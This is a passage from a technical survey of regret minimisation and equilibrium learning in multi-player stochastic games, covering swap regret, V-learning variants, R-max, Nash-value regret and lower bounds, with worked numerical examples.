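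The refutation does weaken one argument for the hypothesis. Rubinstein thought the hypothesis was unlikely to fail because an algorithm that can only run the two circuits, without looking inside them, provably needs exponential time. A 3-SAT algorithm that can only test assignments also needs exponential time, yet a faster algorithm exists because it can read the formula, just as an algorithm for End of the Line can read the circuits.

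## What players using the same algorithm can achieve

Foster and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that give every player low regret against general policies, even in self-play. But self-play lets a designer control how quickly the players' policies change. If every policy changes only a little after each episode, every player's induced MDP also changes only a little, so the values from one episode are a good forecast for the next.

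### Why low regret in each state is not enough

A natural design runs a matrix-game learner such as Hedge in every state and gives it the expected reward of each action from that state onward. Let Qₖ(s, a) be this reward in episode k if the player picks a in s and then follows its current policy μₖ. Write Qₖ(s, μ) for the average when μ picks the action. For every Markov policy μ,

Σₖ [V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ)] = Σ_s Σₖ qₖ(s) · [Qₖ(s, μ) − Qₖ(s, μₖ)],

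where s runs over all step-state pairs and qₖ(s) is the probability that μ would reach s in episode k. The player therefore needs low weighted regret in every state, and it does not know the weights, because they depend on the other players' policies.

The two-step coin game shows the problem. The learner must match the opponent's pick at step 1 to reach the good state, and match again there to earn 1. Suppose the opponent plays heads twice in half of the episodes and tails twice in the other half, and the learner tosses a fair coin at both steps. At step 1 and in the good state, heads and tails each match in half of all episodes, so the learner has no ordinary regret in either place. But a policy that always picks heads reaches the good state only when the opponent is playing heads, so it always wins there. It earns 1/2 per episode, while the learner earns 1/4.

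If the other players change slowly, so do the weights, but the learner must still be able to forget old rewards. Suppose that in some state heads wins for the first K/2 episodes and tails wins afterwards, while the weight is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Hedge adds up rewards from the beginning, so it favours heads almost until the end, and its weighted regret is about K/2 even though the weight changed only once.

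### Swap regret and slowly changing policies

Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, designed an algorithm that adapts to slowly changing weights and also keeps the players' policies from changing fast. Their target is swap regret, which compares the player with a version of itself that replaces some actions by others:

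Swap regret = max over φ of Σₖ [V(φ(μₖ), νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ)].

Here φ assigns a replacement to every action in every state, and φ(μₖ) is μₖ with those replacements. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock against paper K/2 times, then paper against scissors K/2 times, and loses all K games. Always playing scissors would have scored K/2, so the external regret is 3K/2. Replacing rock with scissors and paper with rock would have won every game, so the swap regret is 2K.

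Swap regret is at least as large as external regret against Markov policies, because the replacement rule φ may replace every action in a state with the same one. If every player's swap regret is at most εK, the mixture of the K joint policies is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by using any such rule.

In each state, the algorithm works as follows:

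1. The player keeps one copy of a learner for each action. The copy for action a proposes what to play instead of a.
2. The player chooses probabilities that the proposals leave unchanged. If copy 1 proposes (0.9, 0.1) and copy 2 proposes (0.4, 0.6), the player uses (0.8, 0.2), since 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.8.
3. After the episode, the player sends the values Qₖ(s, ·) to every copy, scaled by the probability of that copy's action.
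4. Each copy shifts some probability towards the better actions by optimistic mirror descent. It counts the latest values twice, the second time as a forecast for the next episode. It never lets a probability fall below a floor f, so an action that has done badly can recover quickly.

The analysis tracks how far the policies move, a quantity called the path length. For each episode, take each player's largest change in any state, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, and add these over the players. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game, the swap regret is at most about

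(total movement over K episodes) / f + f · K.

The paper argues that the squared movements sum to at most a multiple of log K. Total movement is then at most of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, and choosing f = K^(−1/4) gives swap regret of order K^(3/4).

This rate assumes full feedback: after each episode, each player learns the exact value of every action in every state. If players see only their own trajectories, each keeps its policy fixed for a block of episodes and estimates the values from the outcomes. The rate then becomes K^(8/9), and the proof also requires every joint Markov policy to reach every state with at least some fixed positive probability. If players affect one another's rewards but not the transitions, the regret is of order log K.

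### A gap in the bound on movement

The K^(3/4) and K^(8/9) theorems now appear to be unproved. Erez and colleagues still claim sublinear regret for general-sum games in the 2023 conference version of their paper, but Yorulmaz and colleagues report that the 2025 revision guarantees it only when players do not affect one another's transitions. Yorulmaz and colleagues also list polynomial-time independent learning against Markov policies as an open problem.

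They do not explain the change, but one step of the 2022 proof fails. The proof bounds a player's swap regret in one state by a term of order log K, plus a term for how much all the players moved, minus a larger term for how much this player moved in this state. Swap regret is never negative, because φ can leave every action unchanged, so adding up the bounds over all players and states limits the total squared movement.

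The bound within a state leaves out the regret caused by the floor. Suppose each player's reward depends only on its own action, and one of its two actions always earns 1 less than the other. The floor forces the player to choose the worse action with probability at least f, so its swap regret in that state is at least fK, which is about K^(3/4) and far more than log K.

With the missing term restored, the proof allows squared movement of order fK and total movement of order K√f. Dividing by f gives K/√f, which is larger than K for every choice of f, so the bound is vacuous. The algorithm may still have sublinear regret, but this proof does not establish it.

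The result for players who cannot affect one another's transitions avoids the problem, because a fixed Markov policy has the same probability of reaching a given state in every episode. The learner therefore has no changing weights to follow, and the floor can shrink to about 1/K, where the total regret it adds no longer grows with K.

### When one player departs from the algorithm

Even a repaired proof would bound a player's regret only while the others changed their policies slowly. The argument adds up all the players' regret bounds, and the negative term in each player's bound cancels the others' reactions to changes in that player's policy. If one player uses a different algorithm, the sum loses that player's negative term but still includes the others' reactions to that player.

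That player can also change its policy completely between episodes. An opponent in the coin game that chooses at random between heads twice and tails twice moves the weight of the good state between 0 and 1 in about half of the episodes, so the total movement is proportional to K and the regret bound is useless. The opponent in Tian and colleagues' lock does the same at every step.

For matrix games, the learning rule in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, on which Erez and colleagues built, has swap regret of order log K when every player uses it and √K against arbitrary opponents. The lower bounds for arbitrary opponents also cover Markov policies, so no algorithm for general stochastic games can similarly guarantee sublinear regret against arbitrary opponents within polynomially many episodes.

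The original theorem also had a limited benchmark, because it compared each player only with Markov policies.

### Slower learning at earlier steps

Yorulmaz and colleagues obtain low regret against general policies in every stochastic game, but their algorithm does not run in polynomial time. When all players run it under full feedback, without communication or shared randomness, each has regret of order K^((3H−2)/(3H+1)).

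Their algorithm also runs optimistic mirror descent in every state, but it needs no floor under full feedback. It adds 1/A to each probability inside the function that penalises large changes, which keeps the penalty bounded even for an action with probability 0. Instead of relying on movements to cancel, it sets the speed directly. The step size at step h of the episode is

η_h = η₀ · K^(−(3(H−h)+1)/(3H+1)),

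so policies at early steps change slowly and those at later steps change faster. This order suits the problem because the weights at step h depend on what the players do before step h.

With H = 2, K = 10⁷ and η₀ = 1, the step sizes are 10⁻⁴ at step 1 and 10⁻¹ at step 2. Ignoring constants, the regret has three main parts:

- Learning slowly at step 1 costs 1/η₁ = 10⁴.
- The movement of the weights at step 2 costs K · η₁/η₂ = 10⁴.
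- The movement of the values at step 2 costs K · η₂³ = 10⁴.

A faster step 1 would reduce the first source of regret and increase the second. Each additional step in the episode requires another gap in speed, so the regret exponent approaches 1 as episodes get longer. Halving the average regret takes about 5 times as many episodes when H = 2 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.

The constants are also large. For two players with two actions each and H = 10, the theorem guarantees an average regret of 1, out of a possible reward of 10, only after more than 10⁴⁵ episodes. Each episode requires modest computation, so the exponential growth is in the number of episodes, as one would expect from the theorem of Foster and colleagues.

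The algorithm did much better in small experiments by Yorulmaz and colleagues, who ran it on four games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. The largest gain available to any player fell in all four, over 1,000 episodes with full feedback and over 500,000 episodes when players saw only their own trajectories. Every state in these games had a probability of at least 0.05 under every joint Markov policy, so exploration was easy.

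The version for players who see only their own trajectories uses blocks, as Erez and colleagues do, and gives every action a minimum probability. Its guarantee requires reachability, meaning that the players reach every state with probability at least κ whenever they all explore this way. The number of episodes needed is proportional to 1/κ, up to logarithmic factors. In a lock of 40 steps with visible right and wrong states, κ is at most 2⁻³⁹, so the guarantee is of little use there.

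### Discounted games

In a discounted game, a reward at step h counts γ^(h−1) times as much as one at step 1, for some γ below 1, and play may go on forever. Yorulmaz and colleagues run their algorithm on the first L steps of such a game and let everyone play uniformly at random afterwards. The later steps are worth at most γ^L/(1−γ) in total.

To keep that below ε/2 with γ = 0.9, the players need L = 51 steps for ε = 0.1 and L = 73 for ε = 0.01. Because L grows like log(1/ε), the number of episodes is (1/ε)^(O(log(1/ε))) for fixed γ, number of players and number of actions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This quasi-polynomial growth is slower than exponential, but for two players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound still exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰ episodes, which is too many for any practical use.

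Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time algorithm for sparse CCEs is unlikely. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD holds, then for any rational γ and any polynomial limit on the number of policies in the mixture, there is an accuracy, shrinking polynomially with the size of the game, that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves in every discounted game.

The proof adapts the repeated matrix game of Foster and colleagues. Discounting limits the game to about log n rounds when there are n actions, because later rounds would count for too little. Over so few rounds, a deviating player's predictions stay wrong by a constant amount per round. As a result, the reduction can find only approximate Nash equilibria with constant error, so the proof relies on the stronger hypothesis instead of PPAD ≠ P.

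Yorulmaz and colleagues state the hypothesis without the tilde, but their proof uses it only through Rubinstein's theorem, so the lower bound still holds under the hypothesis's original form.

### Finding an equilibrium without low regret along the way

Other methods aim at a good final policy and do not guarantee low regret during learning, as Yorulmaz and colleagues point out for V-learning. V-learning gives a CCE with an error of order 1/√K, and Erez and colleagues note that this rate does not worsen with the number of players. The players need shared random bits to play its output.

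Players running SPoCMAR, a polynomial-time algorithm by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, use common random bits both during and after learning. The resulting equilibrium protects only against Markov deviations.

Under full feedback, the final policy can approach equilibrium faster. *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reduces the error at a rate of about 1/K. At each state, a low-swap-regret learner plays a matrix game whose payoffs are the players' current value estimates. The players know the weights on past episodes because the algorithm's rule for updating values sets them, whereas the weights in regret during play depend on where an unknown deviation would lead.

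Errors can still build up across steps. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) shows that an error grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H each time it passes to the previous step. With H = 10, ten such passes multiply it by less than 2.6. The final policy's gap from a correlated equilibrium is at most 2H times the bound on the largest local regret at any step, averaged over iterations. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) also proves its guarantee for an output policy.

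### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, players can approach a Nash equilibrium without sharing random bits. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) studied independent policy gradient, in which each player adjusts its policy in the direction that increases its own reward. Each player sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. The game must end with positive probability at every step, both players must keep exploring, and one must learn much more slowly than the other.

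Matching pennies shows why the two players need to learn at different speeds. If both take equally small gradient steps, their probabilities of heads eventually swing between 0 and 1. If one player's steps are 1% as large as the other's, the fast player still swings between heads and tails, but the slow player's probability of heads stays within about 0.05 of 1/2. That probability moves back toward 1/2 before the fast player can exploit a large imbalance.

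The theorem shows that the slow player's policies are close to minimax on average after polynomially many episodes, but the fast player's policies may not be. The players must also agree in advance on who is slow, which requires some coordination.

Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors removed this asymmetry in 2021 by having both players use optimistic gradient steps and a slowly changing estimate of the values. Erez and colleagues report that the players' current policies approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√K under full feedback, which implies regret of order √K. If reachability holds and the players learn only from their own trajectories, their regret is of order K^(7/8).

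Decentralized Q-learning (Sayin et al., 2021) applies to discounted zero-sum games. Each player estimates the values of its own actions and plays a smoothed best reply to them. The player updates its estimate of each state's overall value much more slowly, so in the short run each state resembles a fixed zero-sum matrix game, where smoothed best replies converge.

A player using the method does not need to know that it has an opponent. If both players use it, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, provided that step sizes decrease suitably and play can move between all states. The theorem covers only the limit and does not bound the number of episodes needed, so it gives no regret bound for finite K.

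### Potential games

Markov potential games can have more than two players. In these games, a single function Φ of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever only that player changes its policy. The simplest example is a team whose members all receive the same reward. If every player follows the gradient of its own reward, together they perform gradient ascent on Φ, even if none of them knows Φ. Leonardos and co-authors proved in 2021 that the players then come close to a Nash equilibrium in polynomially many steps, with a bound that depends on how hard the states are to reach.

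The equilibrium may be a poor one. Suppose two players each get 1 if both pick A, 0.1 if both pick B, and 0 otherwise. A player gains by moving towards A only if the other picks A with probability above 1/11. If both start by picking A 5% of the time, both end up at B and earn a tenth of what they could. Neither then has any regret, because external regret takes the other player's choice as given.

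The routes differ in the games they cover and in what the players must share:

| Method | Games | Main requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | general-sum | common random index after learning | CCE, but no regret bound while learning |
| SPoCMAR | general-sum | common random bits throughout | CCE against Markov deviations |
| Layered mirror descent (Yorulmaz and colleagues) | general-sum | full feedback, or reachability | low regret against general policies, after exponentially many episodes in H |
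| Independent policy gradient | two-player zero-sum | one slow and one fast player, exploration, random stopping | slow player's policies near minimax on average |
| Decentralized Q-learning | two-player zero-sum, discounted | play can move between all states | Nash equilibrium in the limit |
| Policy gradient in potential games | Markov potential games | all states reachable | Nash equilibrium in polynomially many steps |

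### Two older criteria

Decentralized Q-learning also converges to a best reply if the opponent's policy becomes stationary. Bowling and Veloso had asked for this pair of properties in 2001. They called a learning algorithm rational if it converges to a best reply whenever the other players' policies become stationary, and convergent if it settles on a stationary policy when the others use algorithms from a specified class, usually the same algorithm. If rational players all converge to stationary policies, those policies form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best reply to the rest.

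Their own method makes a player learn slowly while it is winning and fast while it is losing. The proof of convergence covers only repeated games with two players and two actions each, and it assumes that the players can see each other's action probabilities.

In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm extended both properties to repeated games of any finite size with an algorithm called AWESOME, for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". It computes a Nash equilibrium in advance and tests whether the other players' recent actions fit that equilibrium or some other fixed strategies. If they fit other fixed strategies, it plays a best reply. If they fit neither, it returns to the equilibrium.

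These criteria predate the lower bounds for arbitrary opponents by almost two decades. They require nothing against an opponent that neither converges to a stationary policy nor runs the same algorithm, such as the one that draws new labels for the lock in every episode. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the criteria also do not cover a fixed opponent with a memory.

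## Competing with the value of the game against any opponent

In a zero-sum game, a learner can earn close to the minimax value even if its opponent never settles on a fixed policy and runs a different algorithm. The lower bounds for arbitrary opponents do not rule this out, because they concern the best reply to one particular opponent. The minimax policy depends only on the rules of the game, so a learner that knew the rules would have no Nash-value regret from the first episode on.

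A learner that does not know the rules has to learn them during play, and the opponent influences which parts of the game the learner sees.

### Learning the rules from visible actions

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave an early solution for games without episodes, where play goes on indefinitely and the learner wants a high average reward. The learner sees the opponent's action after each step. For each combination of a state and a pair of actions, it records the reward and the states that followed, and it treats the combination as known once it has enough records.

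R-max then plays the minimax policy of a fictitious game that matches the records on all known entries. In this game, each unknown entry gives the largest possible reward and leads to an extra state that gives this reward forever.

The fictitious game is at least as good for the learner as the real one, so its value is at least as high, apart from estimation errors. The learner earns that value unless play reaches an unknown entry, in which case it gains a record of that entry. So in any long enough stretch of play, the learner either earns about the value of the real game or has a good chance of learning something new, which can happen only a limited number of times. The learner never has to decide explicitly whether to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz suspect that an explicit decision would fail, because an opponent may be able to block learning whenever the learner explores.

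With high probability, R-max comes within 2ε of the best average reward after polynomially many steps. The polynomial depends on the mixing time, which is how long the best policy needs to get close to its long-run average. With 10 states, a mixing time of 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, R-max treats an entry as known only after about 64 billion visits. Because the learner fixes ε in advance, the guarantee does not ensure that the average loss shrinks to zero.

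UCSG, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, has sublinear regret. For each entry, it keeps a range of transition probabilities that fit the data. It then computes the policy with the highest guaranteed reward under the most favorable probabilities in these ranges, and follows it until the number of visits to some entry has doubled.

Games without episodes pose a problem that no algorithm can avoid. The opponent may be able to trap the learner in a bad state forever. A learner that knew this would stay away from the state, but one that is still learning may enter it and then lose at every later step. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that traps do not exist, in one of two ways:

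- If the players get from any state to any other within D steps on average, whatever stationary policies they follow, regret over T steps is of order DS√(ABT) for large T.
- If the learner merely has some way to reach any state within D steps on average, whatever the opponent does, regret is of order (D·S²·AB·T²)^(1/3).

*A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) covers the same kind of game and does without the stronger of these assumptions.

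Episodes remove the problem, because a trap can hurt the learner only until the episode ends. For episodic games with visible actions, Xie and colleagues prove a regret bound that becomes √(H⁴S³A³B³K) when the game has finitely many states and actions. Tian and colleagues adapt a form of Q-learning to the same setting and get √(H⁵SABK). Like most bounds in this section, these omit constants and logarithmic factors.

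### One bandit algorithm in every state

All of these methods keep records for each pair of actions, so they can't run when the opponent's actions are hidden. Tian and colleagues point out that the learner then cannot learn the transition probabilities even from infinitely many episodes. It can still compete with the value of the game by using V-learning, which never estimates these probabilities.

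V-learning runs a separate bandit algorithm, which sees only the payoffs of the actions it plays, in every state at every step. Bai and colleagues introduced V-learning for self-play, and Tian and colleagues turned it into V-OL, which works against arbitrary opponents. V-OL keeps an estimate V(h, s) of how much the learner can still earn from state s at step h. It proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, every estimate is H, the largest possible total reward, and every bandit algorithm picks its actions uniformly at random.
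2. In state s at step h, the learner draws an action from that state's current probabilities. It sees its reward r and the next state s′.
3. It gives the state's bandit algorithm the sum r + V(h+1, s′) as the payoff of the action.
4. It moves V(h, s) part of the way towards r + V(h+1, s′) plus a bonus, which shrinks as the number of visits grows.

The bandit algorithm is a version of Hedge that corrects for unobserved payoffs. In the two-step coin game, a match at step 1 leads to the good state. Suppose the learner plays heads at step 1, which it does with probability 0.4, and reaches the good state, whose current estimated value is 0.8. The payoff of heads is 0.8, a loss of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 relative to the largest possible total. V-OL divides this loss by the probability of heads and records 1.2/0.4 = 3. Heads gets a recorded loss in only 40% of visits, so this division makes its average loss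 correct.

The learner does not need to see the opponent's action, because the payoff already includes its effect. If heads leads to the good state in one episode and to the dead state in the next, the bandit algorithm receives a different payoff. Its guarantee covers payoffs that change arbitrarily, so it doesn't matter whether the opponent or chance caused the change. For the same reason, the learner does not need the transition probabilities.

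One can show by working backwards from the last step that the estimates are never much too low. Suppose the estimates at step h+1 are at least the minimax values of their states. In state s, some mixture of actions earns at least the minimax value v(h, s) on average, whatever the opponent does. The bandit algorithm's average payoff is at least what this mixture would have earned, minus the algorithm's regret per visit. The bonus makes up for that regret, so the estimate V(h, s) is at least v(h, s). The Nash-value regret is then at most the total amount by which the estimates for the first state exceed what the learner earns.

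### How much weight to give to old payoffs

The estimates can exceed the learner's earnings for two reasons. One is the bonuses. The other is that each estimate averages payoffs from earlier episodes, when the opponent may have played differently. V-OL has a parameter G ≥ 1 that controls how strongly the average favors recent visits, and the regret bound of Tian and colleagues is, apart from a small term that does not depend on K,

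√(G·H⁵·S·A·K) + K·H/G.

A larger G makes the estimates more current but leaves fewer payoffs in the average, so they are noisier and need larger bonuses. In the self-play version G is 1, which makes the second term KH, the largest possible total reward. That version still works in self-play, where the proof can rely on both players running the same algorithm.

Choosing G to balance the terms gives regret of order H²(SA)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) once K is at least H³SA. In a game with H = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and K = 1,000,000, the best G is about 4.6. On the thousandth visit to a state, the newest payoff has a weight of about 1/22, compared with 1/1,000 in an ordinary average. The regret bound is about 2.2 million out of a possible 10 million, or 2.2 per episode. With a billion episodes, the bound is about 0.2 per episode.

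V-OL's bound was the first sublinear one for learners that can't see their opponents' actions, and it doesn't contain B. Against ten opponents with two actions each, B is 1,024. In the same game with a million episodes, the Q-learning bound √(H⁵SABK) is about 32 million, more than the total reward available, while V-OL's bound is 2.2 million. A learner with several opponents may therefore do better by ignoring their actions even when it can see them. V-OL also runs in polynomial time and stores only a few numbers for each state and action.

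### A benchmark that depends on what the opponent played

In a matching game with one state and one step, the learner and a partner each pick heads or tails, and the learner gets 1 if they match. The minimax value is 1/2, but the learner could earn 1 every time against a partner who always plays heads.

Empirical Nash-value regret, which Liu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, narrows this gap by limiting the opponent at each state to the policies it played there. Backward induction computes the benchmark, starting from u = 0 after step H:

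u(h, s) = max over x of min over k of the average of r(h, s, a, b) + u(h+1, s′),

where the learner draws a from the mixture x and the opponent draws b from its policy νₖ in episode k. The empirical Nash-value regret is the sum over episodes of u at the first state, minus the learner's total reward.

Restricting the opponent cannot lower the value, so this regret is at least as large as Nash-value regret. It is at most the external regret, because the policy that plays the best x in every state earns at least u in every episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, the minimum is over that policy alone, and the benchmark is the reward of the best reply to it.

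Against an opponent who always plays heads, the benchmark in the matching game is 1. If the opponent plays tails in just one episode out of a million, the minimum covers both heads and tails, and the benchmark drops to 1/2, although the best fixed policy in hindsight would still have earned 999,999 in total. The benchmark depends on which policies the opponent used but not on how often, so one unusual episode can remove most of its margin over the minimax value.

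### An algorithm that adapts to the opponent

Liu and colleagues bound this regret by

min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)},

ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game. L is the number of times the opponent changes its policy, plus one. C adds up, over all steps and episodes, the total variation distance between the opponent's policy in the state that play reached and one fixed policy. This fixed policy is the opponent's best defense among all mixtures of the policies it played. C is 0 if the opponent never changes, and it is at most HK.

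For K = 1,000,000 and L = 10, √(LK) is about 3,160, or 0.003 per episode. V-OL's rate, K^(2/3), gives 10,000. The other part of the bound is smaller than 3,160 only if C is below about 10,000. The table shows both parts for four partners in the matching game over a million episodes.

| Partner | L | C | √K + (CK)^(1/3) | √(LK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always heads | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ten long stretches, heads and tails in turn | 10 | 500,000 | 8,900 | 3,160 |
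| a fair coin, but heads for certain in 1,000 scattered episodes | 2,001 | 500 | 1,800 | 44,700 |
| heads and tails in alternate episodes | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 8,900 | 1,000,000 |

In the second and fourth rows, the best defense is to flip a fair coin, and both "always heads" and "always tails" are at distance 1/2 from it. C therefore measures the opponent's distance from its best defense, which can be large even when the opponent rarely changes strategy.

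Mao and co-authors designed the underlying method for self-play. It divides the visits to each state into epochs, each longer than the last by a factor of 1 + η. The state's estimate stays fixed during an epoch. At the end, it becomes that epoch's average payoff plus a bonus, and the bandit algorithm restarts. Liu and colleagues prove that the regret is of order ηC + √(K/η). A smaller η gives more and shorter epochs, which helps against a changing opponent but wastes more visits on restarts.

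The best η depends on C, which the learner doesn't know, but the learner can compute how far its estimates for the first state exceed the rewards it has collected. If this gap exceeds the theorem's bound for an opponent that has not changed, the opponent must have changed (except with small probability), and the algorithm restarts. The first block allows four runs with η = 1/H, then one with η = 1/(4H), which suits an opponent with a larger C. If that run also triggers a restart, the next block allows 16 runs and ends with η = 1/(16H), and so on.

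The result also answered a question that Tian and colleagues had left open, by showing that V-learning can have external regret of order √K against a fixed opponent.

### Why a fixed schedule loses K^(2/3)

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues explained why the epoch method has trouble getting regret below K^(2/3). In their example, a two-step game, the learner visits the same state at step 2 in every episode and has only one action there. Over a million episodes, the opponent causes no loss in the first 990,000 and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000.

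A running average of the losses in that state rises to 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the averages add up to about 50, while the true losses add up to 10,000. Any bandit algorithm at step 1 that learned from these averages would barely adjust to the change.

A learner with only one action could not have avoided the loss, so the proof uses a game with two states at step 2, a safe state where the loss is always 0 and a risky state. One of the learner's three actions at step 1 leads to the risky state. The opponent sets the loss there to 0 at first and then switches once to 1. The epoch method's estimate for the risky state stays at 0 until the current epoch ends, so until then the learner keeps choosing the risky action as often as before and incurs a loss of 1 each time.

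Shorter epochs would reveal the switch sooner, but if η is at most K^(−1/3), which is 0.01 here, no epoch has more than 40,000 episodes. For this case, the proof uses an opponent that never changes and a game where one of the three actions is about 0.0002 worse than the others. No epoch is long enough to detect this difference, and each new bandit algorithm starts over.

Epochs of W episodes add about W to the regret from reacting late and about K/√W from relearning. With K = 1,000,000, both terms are 10,000 when W = 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of K^(2/3)/192, which is only about 52 for a million episodes, so it is mainly useful for showing how fast regret must grow.

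The lower bound also covers only versions of the method with a fixed η. In both games the opponent changes its policy at most once, so L is at most 2 and the adaptive algorithm from February has regret of order √K. The lower bound therefore doesn't determine that algorithm's worst case.

### Weighing whole tables of predicted values

The same paper gives an algorithm whose empirical Nash-value regret is of order

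H^(3/2)·S·√(AK)

against any opponent, with hidden actions and high probability. Here S counts the states of all H steps together. Instead of one estimate per state that changes over time, the algorithm keeps a huge collection of fixed tables. Each table predicts the remaining loss from every state after the first step.

A table that never changes avoids the problem of outdated averages. Its error at a step is the loss at that step plus its prediction for the next state, minus its prediction for the current one. When these errors are summed over an episode, each prediction is added once and subtracted once, leaving the episode's actual loss. In V-learning, each state's estimate changes on its own schedule, so the predictions do not cancel and the difference can build up.

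The algorithm gives each table a weight and a separate policy, which learns as if the table's predictions were correct. It lowers the weight of tables that predicted too little loss. In each state, the learner plays a mixture of the tables' policies.

In the game with the risky state, a table that predicts a loss of 1 in that state has a policy that learns to avoid it, while a table that predicts 0 gives its policy no reason to do so. The second table gains no advantage during the 990,000 episodes when the risky state causes no loss, because the first table's policy also loses nothing by picking a safe action. Once the risky state starts causing losses, the second table's weight begins to fall.

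The mixture may have to differ from state to state. Predictions from different tables then do not cancel, which brings back a smaller version of the problem. The learner could keep the leftover terms from hurting it by following, in each state, the table with the lowest prediction. But that table may have a tiny weight, and the algorithm would then have to scale up its feedback so much that the feedback became very noisy. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses the mixtures that minimise the combined harm from the leftover terms and the noise, in the worst case over all transition probabilities the opponent might cause. Liu and colleagues prove that this worst-case harm is always small.

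Ignoring constants and logarithms, in a game with H = 10, A = 2 and 5 states per step (so S = 50), the new bound falls below V-OL's after about 1.25 million episodes. After a billion episodes, the new bound is 0.07 per episode and V-OL's is 0.2. The new bound grows with K and A at the best possible rate. It is still larger than H√(SAK), a known lower bound for single-agent learning, by a factor of √(HS), which is about 22 in this game.

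The algorithm is too slow to use, because its running time grows faster than the cube of the number of prediction tables. The predictions are multiples of 1/(HK), so with a million episodes this game has about 10^298 tables. Even the small game with the safe and the risky state has about a trillion. V-OL and the adaptive epoch method are efficient, but their worst-case regret bounds are of order K^(2/3). Liu and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √K.

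### An opponent who moves second

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, had already proved a bound of order √K for hidden actions, but with a lower benchmark. They study robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over rewards and next states. At every step, an adversary sees the learner's action and then picks a distribution from the set. They use this setting because a learner in the real world can rarely model everything. For example, a household robot may be able to predict its own movements with fixed probabilities but predict only roughly what the people around it might do.

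Their benchmark is the largest reward the learner can guarantee against such an adversary. In the matching game, an opponent who sees the learner's choice first can always avoid a match, so this reward is 0 instead of 1/2. A learner that never earned anything would have no regret by this measure. Liu and colleagues noted in February that the bound therefore does not imply a √K bound on ordinary Nash-value regret.

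The benchmark can be higher if the opponent's behavior is more regular. The learner considers many possible descriptions of the environment, each of which limits what the opponent may do, and it has low regret with respect to every true description. If the opponent always plays heads, "heads always wins" is a true description and guarantees a reward of 1. If the opponent tosses a fair coin in every episode, the benchmark is 1/2. If the opponent alternates between heads and tails, a true description must allow for either action being certain to lose, so the benchmark is 0. Empirical Nash-value regret would use 1/2 in that last case.

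Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns which descriptions fit by imitating a prediction market. Each description is a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's current forecast. A true description would gain wealth whenever the forecast was far from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than this total, so the forecast cannot be badly wrong for long. An extra bettor gains wealth when the forecast reward is higher than the reward the learner gets, which keeps the learner from being too optimistic.

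For robust MDPs, the regret is at most of order H√(S³AK), where S is the number of states per step and rewards are scaled so that the adversary can keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient either.

### What the value of the game is worth

In the matching game, a learner that picks heads or tails by a coin toss in every episode has no Nash-value regret. But if the other player always plays heads, the learner earns on average only half of what it would by always playing heads too.

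Algorithms that learn the rules can end up playing like this. If the partner has only ever played heads, R-max treats the results of the partner's tails as unknown and assumes they give the maximum reward. Heads therefore always wins in its fictitious game, so it plays heads and earns 1 per round. If the partner later mixes heads and tails for long enough to make all four entries known, R-max tosses a fair coin from then on. It does so even if the partner goes back to playing heads forever, because the minimax policy does not depend on what the partner does.

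V-OL does better here. In a game with one state and one step, it is a bandit algorithm with low external regret, so it would learn to play heads. In longer games, Tian and colleagues show that V-OL earns more than the value when the opponent makes mistakes that benefit even the minimax policy. That guarantee adds nothing in the matching game, where the minimax policy is to flip a fair coin, which earns 1/2 against every opponent.

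The benchmark is also low when the other player isn't working against the learner. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both always play heads, they are in an equilibrium that gives each of them the maximum, but the learner's minimax value is still 1/2, because it is computed as if the other player wanted to prevent a match. In games with many players, Tian and colleagues use the value the learner can secure if all the others work together against it. They argue that this is reasonable because a learner controls only its own actions and the others might cooperate against it.

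Long episodes can make the guarantee empty. If the coin game lasts ten steps and the learner must match the partner at every step to get a reward of 1, the minimax value is 1/1,024, which adds up to about 977 over a million episodes. The learner could earn a total of a million against a partner who always plays heads. Yet a learner that never gets a reward has a Nash-value regret of only about 977, which is less than √K = 1,000.

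## Opponents who are stationary, change rarely or reveal their policy

A learner can earn more than the minimax value if it can make assumptions about its opponent. The results below still target external regret, but they restrict what the opponent may do. Whether a learner can rely on such a restriction depends partly on whether its own data would reveal a violation, and often they would not.

### An opponent with one fixed Markov policy

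If the opponent follows the same Markov policy in every episode, averaging over its actions induces a fixed MDP, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The learner does not need to see the opponent's actions, because its own trajectories are samples from that MDP.

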